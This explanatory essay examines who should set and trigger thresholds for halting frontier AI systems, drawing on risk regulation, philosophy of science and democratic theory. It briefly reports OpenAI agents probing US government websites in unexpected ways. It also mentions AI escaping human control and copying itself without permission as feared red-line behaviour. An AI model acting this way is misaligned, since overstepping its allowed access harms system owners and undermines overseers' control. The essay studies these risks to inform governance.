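# Who should decide the risk thresholds that trigger halting an AI system

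## What a halting threshold is and who could set it

A halting threshold is a limit beyond which the people responsible for an artificial intelligence (AI) system stop training it, keep it from the public or switch it off. These systems are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Researchers and the companies themselves worry that these models could help people attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, or could escape human control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", though good choices can make them very small. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and someone needs the power to stop the work when the risk exceeds that level.

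### Three ways to halt a system

A company can pause training, the process in which a model learns from data. Anthropic put off pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. OpenAI paused in September 2026 under more pressure, after its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. According to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, this was the company's second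 pause in three months, and OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again. The main drawback of a pause is lost time, which falls almost entirely on the company. A pause is also easy to undo, because training can restart whenever somebody decides it should.

Withholding release comes later, after the company has paid for training. OpenAI withheld a model named GPT-6.1 Astra that by its own account "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. That same month, Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for the time being but let some people use it, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company loses sales and would-be users lose any benefit from the model, but the company can reverse the decision at any time. Staff can still use a withheld model, and thieves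 can try to steal it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they decide to do so than about public releases.

Of the three, shutting down a system already in use disrupts other people the most, since people and firms may have built their work around it. The European Commission has had the power to restrict access to models since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A month later, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A recall works if the model runs on the company's own servers, but it works badly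 if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because copies then sit on machines that no company or regulator controls. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model or remove its safety layers, which is why Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treated open weights as potentially more dangerous than ordinary public access.

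An early halt disrupts the public little and prevents the most harm, but whoever orders it has to predict how a model that does not exist yet will behave. By the time a system is shut down, there may be real incidents to use as evidence, but some of the damage may be irreversible.

### What the limit can measure

Much of the later literature draws on *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which separates three kinds of limit. One of these, the risk threshold, is a probability and severity of harm above which the risk counts as unacceptable. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, a risk threshold might cap how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

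A capability threshold is a limit defined by something a model can do, usually paired with safeguards the company must have in place once the model can do it. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens.

Compute thresholds are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is subject to stricter rules. Koessler and colleagues recommended using compute only as a filter to pick out models for closer inspection, because it is a poor guide to danger. This is hard to dispute, since a small, efficient model can be dangerous and a large one harmless.

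A red line is a capability or behaviour that counts as unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place. For example, an AI system copying itself onto other computers without human permission would be a red line if this were banned without exception. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to arms control, international humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints, and cites the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign with international signatories.

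Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. OpenAI's 2023 policy used "risk thresholds" for limits on what its models could do. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's lists abilities, such as automating an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Anterola and colleagues noted that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

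### Why companies rely on capability thresholds

In principle, a risk threshold is better than a capability threshold. People outside the company care about harm, which depends on the number of would-be attackers and the state of society's defences as well as on what a model can do. A risk threshold can also apply the same unit, deaths or dollars, to both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that a company does not guard heavily against one danger and lightly against another that is just as bad. And if the company sets the number beforehand, it cannot see an unwelcome estimate and then decide that the risk was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues made all of these points, but still advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

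Their reason was that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to count, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement. Companies know their models, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a threshold also has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

Testing a capability is easier than estimating the harm it could cause. Evaluators have tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which no model completed before 2026. In the results that Anterola and colleagues collected, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. These results are still inexact, because 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and models do better with a larger computing budget. But estimating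 expected harm from the test results took far more guesswork. Anterola and colleagues had to assume how many attacks would happen and how exposed the public would be under each form of release, and for biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support a number.

Koessler and colleagues proposed a three-step compromise. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, which evaluators can test. Practice has lagged behind this proposal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded companies' safety policies, found that OpenAI defined severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but did not explicitly tie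 its capability thresholds to that definition. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds.

### The five parts of a threshold decision

"Halt if the risk is above 1 in 10,000" sounds like one decision. It contains five, and different people can make them.

Someone has to choose the measure of harm. It could count deaths, injuries or money lost, over a year or over a model's lifetime, and it could cover all the harm in the world or only the increase that the model causes. Koessler and colleagues preferred to measure the increase where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime, but warned that each company might then excuse its own recklessness by pointing to its competitors'. The number also depends on which hazards the limit covers. US rocket launch regulators once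 allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three together, which is only slightly looser than the previous total of 90 in a million.

The limit is the number itself, and choosing it means weighing lives against benefits, which no calculation can settle. As far as Koessler and colleagues could tell, most regulators reviewed and copied the limits of other industries or countries.

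The risk estimate is the part that most plainly calls for technical knowledge.

The next choice is where to place the burden of proof in uncertain cases: whether someone must show that a system is dangerous before halting it, or that it is safe before continuing. This involves a trade-off between two errors, stopping a harmless system and letting a harmful one through. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shifts some of the burden to the developer by requiring a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities.

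Finally, somebody orders the halt. That could be a chief executive, a company board with a veto or a public authority.

Existing arrangements already divide these parts. Legislators in California and New York have written a measure of harm into law: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Yet California's law, as Anterola and colleagues read it, penalises a developer only for breaking its own safety framework, so the company still picks the limit and makes the estimate. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The parts could be divided further, for example with the public choosing the limit, engineers estimating the risk and a regulator giving the order.

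### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to release a model, and its best estimate is that the release adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 1,000 people. Experts' estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the number killed. The central estimate gives 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 deaths a year, or an average of one death per decade. The lowest estimate gives 0.01 a year and the highest gives 1. These are averages over many years, almost all with no deaths and a very rare one with a thousand.

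If the central estimate is compared with the limit, the release goes ahead under a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year and is stopped under a limit of 1 in 20,000, on the same evidence. Real limits differ by much more. Koessler and colleagues cited a survey of official limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, a British authority treated a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office set the corresponding limits at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. The invented release's estimated risk equals the British limit for unacceptable risk and is 100,000 times the Swiss one.

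Dutch nuclear guidance shows why expected deaths may be the wrong measure. Its limit works out to 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. A hundredfold increase in deaths therefore lowers the permitted probability ten-thousandfold. Under this formula, one large disaster counts as worse than many small accidents with the same total number of deaths.

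When experts disagree about the risk, we can interpret the rule that opponents must show danger before a halt to mean that every expert's estimate must be above the limit. We can interpret the rule that the company must show safety before release to mean that no estimate can be above it.

| Yearly limit for 1,000 deaths | Danger must be shown before halting | Safety must be shown before release |
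|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 (invented) | Release | Release |
| 1 in 10,000 (the British upper line) | Release | Halt |
| 1 in a billion (the Swiss upper line) | Halt | Halt |

The outcome depends entirely on the burden of proof at the British limit, but not at all at the other two, because the experts' estimates all fall on the same side of each.

Even the choice of how to combine the estimates, which seems technical, can change the result. Suppose three experts estimate the risk at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 10,000, but the mean is about 1 in 2,700 because the highest estimate dominates it. Under a limit of 1 in 5,000, the release would be allowed if the median were used but not if the mean were.

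The company could also restrict the release to vetted customers. If that cut the risk to a tenth, the estimates would range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and the model would fall just within the British limit even if the company had to prove safety. An auditor would have to check whether vetting reduces the risk that much.

### Who could decide, and how to judge them

Experts, a regulator or the affected community could set these numbers. The experts could work inside the company or sit on an independent panel. The regulator would be a public authority with legal power to enforce the limit. The affected community means the people who would bear the harm, or bodies that they control and that speak for them. Koessler and colleagues favoured regulators, arguing that the risks fall largely on people outside the companies, which gives companies poor incentives to set the limit where society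 would want it. They also allowed for public consultation and listed the consent of the affected individuals among the possible grounds for accepting a risk.

One test of a decider is legitimacy. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to decide, and in the perceived sense if others accept that it has that right. People may accept a body that has no good claim to decide, or reject one that does.

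Another test is whether the deciding body could be captured, meaning steered towards the interests of those it is meant to constrain, or of those who fund or convene it. This concern applies particularly to experts. Ziosi and colleagues cited research on early audits of AI systems in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the scope of the work and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Regulators and community bodies also depend on others for money and information.

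Decision quality is how well a decision uses the evidence, fits the values of those affected and holds up against later events. For rare catastrophes, the last of these is nearly impossible to observe. Ten years without a catastrophe after the hypothetical release would be the expected result under any of the three experts' estimates.

AI systems have been halted too rarely and too recently for those cases alone to test the three deciders, so evidence must also come from other fields. Hazardous industries have the longest experience with numerical limits, but they offer little evidence about handing decisions to the people at risk. Clinical trials are useful because patients face uncertain harms in exchange for possible benefits, and because trials often have independent committees that can recommend stopping early. However, trial participants have agreed to take part and stand to gain from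 the treatment or at least the care, unlike someone whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack. Citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot to hear evidence and deliberate, show how laypeople handle technical and moral questions when they have time to think. But they usually only advise, and they need weeks or months, whereas OpenAI's September pause came within hours of its disclosure. Disability services offer cases of co-governance, in which an affected group holds a formal share of decision power. Disabled people have their own organisations and direct experience of the services, but the people a frontier model might harm could live anywhere, mostly do not know they are the ones at risk, and have no organisation to represent them.

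## The arguments for experts, regulators and affected people

### Experts and small probabilities

The argument for letting experts set the thresholds is that a threshold has no effect unless someone can tell whether a system's risk exceeds it, and only people who understand both the model and the hazard can do that. Laypeople would have to guess, and they misjudge small probabilities in predictable ways.

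The best-known defence of the claim about laypeople is *Probability Neglect* (2002), by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He argued that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people think about how bad it would be and hardly at all about how likely it is. He drew on an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and only $10 for a 99% chance. Anyone who thinks about an engineered pandemic in this way will hardly care whether the limit is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

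But laypeople who disagree with experts are not always wrong about the numbers. *Rating the Risks* (1979), by the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, compared how experts and laypeople ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while the experts put it 20th. Yet the same laypeople gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. They worried about a disastrous year, and the Dutch nuclear limits described earlier reflect the same worry. Sunstein responded to such research by arguing that much of the gap still comes from error, as when people notice a technology's dangers and overlook its benefits.

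Both sides agree that experts should estimate the risk, but they disagree about who should set the limit. Sunstein has a point here, because people in Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments barely responded to probabilities even when they were told them. Experiments would have to test whether time, explanation and discussion correct this.

### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner raised a philosophical objection that applies to the estimate as well. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles contains no defective ones. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so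 scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to someone else. For AI, experts would report a risk, such as 1 in 10,000, with a range, and a regulator or the public would compare it with the limit. Rudner had already argued that scientists must accept that a probability is about right before they can report it.

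Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's argument with a real case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the pollutant dioxin, disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Before they can report any probability, pathologists have to decide how to classify the borderline slides. Counting them as cancer raises the chance of a false alarm, while counting them as healthy raises the chance of missing a real danger.

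AI evaluators make choices of this kind too. Suppose a model completes a certain cyberattack in 5% of attempts. If evaluators let it try ten times, the chance that it fails every time is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and they may then record that it lacks the ability. With 50 attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 8%, but the test costs five times as much. The number of attempts is more than a technical choice, because it determines how often a dangerous model will pass.

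Rudner's argument shows that experts make value judgements, but it does not prove that they should lose the decision, because somebody else could make those judgements for them in advance. For example, a legislature might require tests to catch any ability with a 5% success rate at least nine times out of ten. An evaluator could then work out that this takes 45 attempts. Setting rules in advance works well for choices that people can foresee and write down, but much less well for the hundreds of small judgements in modelling how an attack would unfold.

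### Reading preferences from behaviour, or asking

Experts might also avoid imposing their own values by finding out what risks the public already accepts. The American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so that analysts could infer the public's "revealed preferences" from accident statistics and economic data. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit.

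In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues tested the assumption that current levels of risk show what people find acceptable. They used a method known as "expressed preferences", which means asking people directly. 76 participants from the League of Women Voters judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and said what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants thought most current risks were too high, which counts against the assumption. They also saw little relation between current risks and benefits, although they were willing to accept more risk where the benefit was larger.

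Acceptable risk can be inferred from people's behavior (the revealed-preference method) or measured by questionnaire, and both methods have weaknesses. People may put up with a risk because they do not know about it or have no alternative, and they may demand great safety in a questionnaire because they give up nothing by doing so. For frontier AI, the revealed-preference method also has almost no data to draw on. There is no long record of accidents, and using a chatbot does not show that someone accepts a risk of an engineered pandemic, which they would face whether or not they used it. The remaining options are to ask people or to give the choice to someone entitled to make it for them.

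### Regulators and their mandate

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said his company believes "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The argument for regulators builds on this objection. Because the risk falls largely on people outside the company, the company should not decide alone how much of it they must bear. Whoever decides needs authority from those people, the power to make companies comply and a duty to answer for mistakes, and only a public authority has all three. Expert panels and citizens' assemblies can advise a company to stop, but they cannot fine it, and voters cannot remove them.

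Recent American policy illustrates why risk thresholds need legal force. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the Trump administration's "morally binding" accord with AI companies left them free to define the scope of their own oversight. Regulators also need technical knowledge to enforce thresholds well. In November 2026, two groups of advisers to the European Commission recommended in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of their developers. Even if a regulator can enforce a threshold, a company whose own tests are used still controls the estimate of whether its system has crossed it.

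One objection to regulators is that their mandates are national while the harm may be global. An American regulator answers to American voters, but a pathogen made with an American model could kill people anywhere. Defenders of regulators can point to treaties and to the power of large markets. The EU, for example, can keep a model out of Europe wherever it was trained. But a market ban does not stop a developer from training the model in California, and it gives Nigerians no say in what American or European regulators decide. A treaty would at least involve the Nigerian government.

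The other objection is that voters delegate very little. They choose between parties on dozens of issues at once, the winners pass a law that forbids "unreasonable" risk, and an official few voters could name sets the threshold. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, called voting every few years "a very thin stream of data" in remarks that the AI Now Institute (2026) published. Regulators can strengthen their link to voters by publishing draft limits, inviting comments and giving reasons that a court can review. Even a weak mandate from voters is more than a chief executive has, so this objection is a reason to consult people better rather than leave the decision to companies.

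### People who bear the risk

The case for the affected community rests partly on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a version of it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Some principle must determine who belongs to a group, because the group cannot vote on its membership until somebody decides who may take part in that vote. We usually let people who share a territory decide together. If the reason is that their interests are linked, it applies equally to anyone else whose interests are at stake.

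Who is affected depends on what the group decides, so we cannot identify the affected people beforehand. Goodin concluded that the group should include everyone who might be affected. He accepted that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, and where that is impractical he looked to alternatives, such as compensating outsiders for harm. Giving almost everyone a vote sounds absurd for most decisions, but less so for decisions about a frontier model that could start a pandemic, because nearly everyone is at risk and people who die cannot be compensated.

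In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, and that others may override this right only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Standard risk-benefit analysis, by contrast, approves an activity if its total benefits are larger than its total risks, even if the benefits go to a company's shareholders and the risks fall on people who gain nothing.

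A right against all risk would seem to forbid driving, because every driver endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. Hansson's exception permits driving, since most people who face danger from other drivers also drive or rely on those who do. Frontier AI fits the exception less well. A patient whose medicine came from AI research gets something in exchange for the risk, but a subsistence farmer without internet access may get very little. Whether a company qualifies for the exception therefore depends on how widely it shares the benefits as well as how much risk it imposes. The exception does not by itself require that the farmer decide, because a conscientious regulator could apply it too, though the farmer knows more than the regulator about whether the arrangement benefits him.

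People abroad are the easiest of the hard cases for these principles. Their claim is as strong as anyone's, but they have no institution in which to press it.

Future people are harder to include because they cannot take part. Somebody has to speak for them, as the Future Generations Commissioner does in Wales. But future people can neither choose nor dismiss the commissioner, so in practice an appointed official decides for them. It is also unclear what they would want, since a catastrophe could deprive them of everything and an unnecessary halt could deprive them of cures. People alive now face both risks too, because a halt also affects patients waiting for a treatment. Goodin's principle includes those patients, along with the company's employees and investors, so it covers more people than the affected community.

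Affected people also disagree with one another. Suppose a model could kill 1,000 people, and five affected people each name the highest yearly probability of that harm they would accept in return for the model's benefits. Their answers are 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The limit is 1 in a million if everyone must consent, but 1 in 10,000 if a majority is enough, because three of the five accept that much risk. Letting affected people decide therefore also requires choosing a voting rule, which in this example changes the limit a hundredfold. Requiring unanimity protects the most cautious person, but it lets that person deny the model to everyone else.

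### Whether many ordinary judges decide well

So far the argument for affected people concerns their right to decide. A separate argument is that a large group of ordinary people will also decide well. The oldest version is a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two possible answers, one of them correct, and the majority wins. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others, then the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

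With 101 voters, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are. The probability of this is the sum of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k) for k from 51 to 101, where p is each voter's chance of being right and C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101.

| Group | Each member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 101 independent voters | 55% | 84.4% |
| 101 independent voters | 45% | 15.6% |
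| 5 independent experts | 75% | 89.6% |
| 101 voters whose shared evidence is sometimes misleading | 55% on average | 66.6% |

Asking more people magnifies a small disadvantage as well as a small advantage. If laypeople tend to be wrong about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, asking more of them makes a wrong decision more likely. A few good experts can also outperform a crowd of slightly competent laypeople, as the third row shows.

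Independence is the weakest assumption. It means that one voter being right doesn't change the chance that the others are. Secret ballots do not guarantee this, because voters who see the same evidence tend to go wrong together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. In the table's last row, the evidence is sound two-thirds of the time and misleading otherwise. Each voter is right 65% of the time when it is sound and 35% when it is misleading, so the average is still 55%. But the majority is now right only when the evidence is sound, so even a million voters would be right no more than about two-thirds of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved that, under more realistic assumptions, large groups remain fallible but still do better than small ones. Members of an assembly on AI would all hear the same briefing, so its quality would matter more than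 the number of members. Expert panels have the same problem if all their members rely on one company's test results.

Condorcet's theorem also requires that a correct answer exist before anyone votes. The question "Is the risk above 1 in 10,000?" has one, even if nobody can find it. It is less clear that "Is a risk of 1 in 10,000 too high?" has one, and critics of this kind of argument for democracy deny that such questions do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a standard the society already shares would be enough to make an answer correct, without any deeper moral truth. If there is no correct limit, the theorem gives no reason to prefer either a crowd or experts. The philosopher David Estlund, who objects to rule by experts on other grounds, accepts that some people judge better than others. But he argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded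 could fairly refuse to be ruled by them.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, relies more on a group's diversity than on its size. She draws on a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example in which a problem has four solutions, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The best single solver can get from 1/4 to 1/2 and from 3/4 to 1, but gets stuck at 1/2. Another solver is worse on average but can get from 1/2 to 3/4. Taking turns, the two always reach the best solution, whereas any number of copies of the best solver would still get stuck at 1/2.

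The example works because it assumes that everyone values the solutions in the same way, nobody ever makes a solution worse, someone can always improve a solution that falls short of the best, and the "experts" are all copies of one person. Under assumptions that Romaniega considers more realistic, with no copies, ability beats diversity. Grim, Singer and colleagues ran simulations in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* and found that the result is sensitive to how random the problem is. They advised against interpreting it broadly. Mayo-Wilson offers a more modest defence, that Hong and Page showed that picking the best individuals does not always produce the best team. This is true but much weaker than the claim Landemore needs.

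The shared-values assumption matters most when the diversity argument is applied to halting. People looking for ways a model could cause harm broadly agree on what counts as success, so a varied team may find dangers that similar experts would miss. But people choosing a limit disagree about what a good limit is. The diversity argument therefore supports letting outsiders help estimate the risk more than it supports letting them choose the limit. The better argument for letting them choose the limit is that they have a right to decide.

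### Proposals to give the public a say

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, proposed that randomly chosen citizens help govern AI. In September 2026, Landemore went further and proposed that a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, set the pace of frontier AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Tang, describes the race between companies, and between the United States and China, as a "stag hunt", a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only for fear that the others will.

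Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down, while a company that races gains 2 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gains 0. A company should slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two-thirds, because at that point the expected gain from slowing down (3 × 2/3) equals the 2 it would get from racing. It therefore needs assurance about its rival rather than coercion. Landemore and Tang argue that this assurance takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe, and that evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government.

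The argument depends on the companies' preferences. If racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down were worth more than a shared slowdown, each company would break the agreement even if it trusted the other completely. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, which takes penalties to solve. Landemore and Tang believe that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks ruin unlikely may disagree. Landemore and Tang's argument also supports independent witnesses more than lay ones, since an international inspectorate could be credible too. Ordinary citizens have a stronger claim to choose the threshold that the inspectors apply than to act as witnesses.

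A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a way to consult the world. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what the technology should do and should never do, and would produce a draft within months. People would then revise the draft in online discussions moderated by AI. Local and national assemblies would follow, ending in a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the result. The final text would have the standing of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face consequences for violating.

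She acknowledges that chatbot users do not represent humanity, that models have values of their own, and that it would be hard to see how a model turned the answers into a draft. The companies that the document is meant to constrain would also collect and summarise the answers, which creates a risk of capture. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, doubts that they would work at the global level, because global institutions cannot enforce an assembly's recommendations and global consultations tend to produce statements too broad to implement. Participants from every country would have to agree on a threshold as specific as "no more than a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of 1,000 deaths", because "AI must be safe" would be too vague to use.

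Tang later recalled telling citizens, as digital minister, "I really don't know what is proportionate" and inviting them to work it out together. According to Tang, Taiwan now holds an assembly for every category of AI risk, drawing on the people harmed by systems in that category, and these assemblies decide the terms on which the systems may enter the country. This comes closer than any global plan to giving the affected community a decision, though it works best for harms such as fraud, where people already know they are victims. Tang also acknowledged the limits of random selection in an interview published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, saying that even an assembly of 10,000 leaves out nearly everyone on Earth, so the rest need other ways to take part.

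Two of Tang's views complicate the case for a public halting threshold. According to a record from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang prefers the approach of cybersecurity to that of nuclear non-proliferation. Cybersecurity defenders assume that breaches will happen and keep finding and fixing weaknesses, while non-proliferation draws a single line between what everyone may do and what almost nobody may. At a workshop in Tokyo, according to the transcript on archive.tw (2026), Tang also said governments should commit in advance not to do certain things, such as censoring everything online, even if a popular vote demands it. Tang compared this to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the sirens. A risk limit could be the same kind of commitment if a country adopted it before an AI race made it tempting to break.

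The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would give both scientists and the public a veto. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would not be lifted before there was broad scientific consensus that this would be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 71,390 signatures.

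The statement puts the burden of proof on developers and sensibly has scientists assess safety while the public decides whether it wants the result. Requiring both to agree makes a reckless approval less likely but a needless ban more likely. If each group independently approved a dangerous project 20% of the time, both would approve it only 4% of the time. But if each also independently rejected a safe project 20% of the time, that project would be blocked 36% of the time. People who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic if it goes wrong will accept that trade-off. The statement leaves open what counts as "broad" or "strong" and who would measure it, so somebody would still have to set those thresholds.

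### Speed and secrecy

Assemblies are too slow for an emergency, and they do much of their work in public, where details of what a dangerous model can do could help an attacker. These are good reasons not to let an assembly order a halt, but they matter little for choosing the limit, because people can decide what yearly chance of a thousand deaths is too high without quick reactions or secret evidence.

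In a 2026 post, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue divides the work among citizens, specialists and officials. A citizens’ assembly would say in advance how much risk society will accept and what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists would diagnose an incident, officials would act within those limits, and an assembly would later review whether the officials had acted legitimately.

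Specialists who estimate the risk still make judgments that affect the outcome, even when someone else sets the limit. In the earlier worked example, the choice between the median and the mean of the experts' estimates determined whether the release went ahead. Whoever sets the limit should therefore also set the burden of proof, the rule for combining estimates and how often a test may miss a dangerous ability. Otherwise the specialists can in effect change the limit without anyone noticing.

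Secrecy causes more trouble at the review. To judge whether officials were right to halt a model, or not to, an assembly has to see what they knew at the time, and some of that will be classified or commercially confidential. If officials provide an edited account, they choose what their reviewers learn. A few members could get security clearance and read everything, but the rest would have to trust those members' conclusions.

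## Who sets and triggers AI halts today

The companies that build frontier models make most of the decisions about when to halt them. They choose the risk limit and estimate the risk, and they ordered every halt described below. Among public authorities, California's legislature has defined a measure of harm, and the European Commission can take a model off the market, but neither has said how probable a disaster must be before a company has to stop.

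### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. Companies were to set the thresholds "with input from trusted actors" (quoted in Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*).

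The commitments give home governments as an example of trusted actors. Each company also agrees to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as civil society and the public take part in assessing its risks, so a company can comply by saying that no outsiders take part.

### Who decides inside three companies

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for the dangers it tracks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which researchers from the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' policies, describes how OpenAI makes decisions under the framework. Staff submit their test results and planned safeguards in separate reports to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and may do so without the group, but the board can reverse the decision.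 OpenAI commits to halting further development at a Critical threshold, but not to withdrawing a model already in use.

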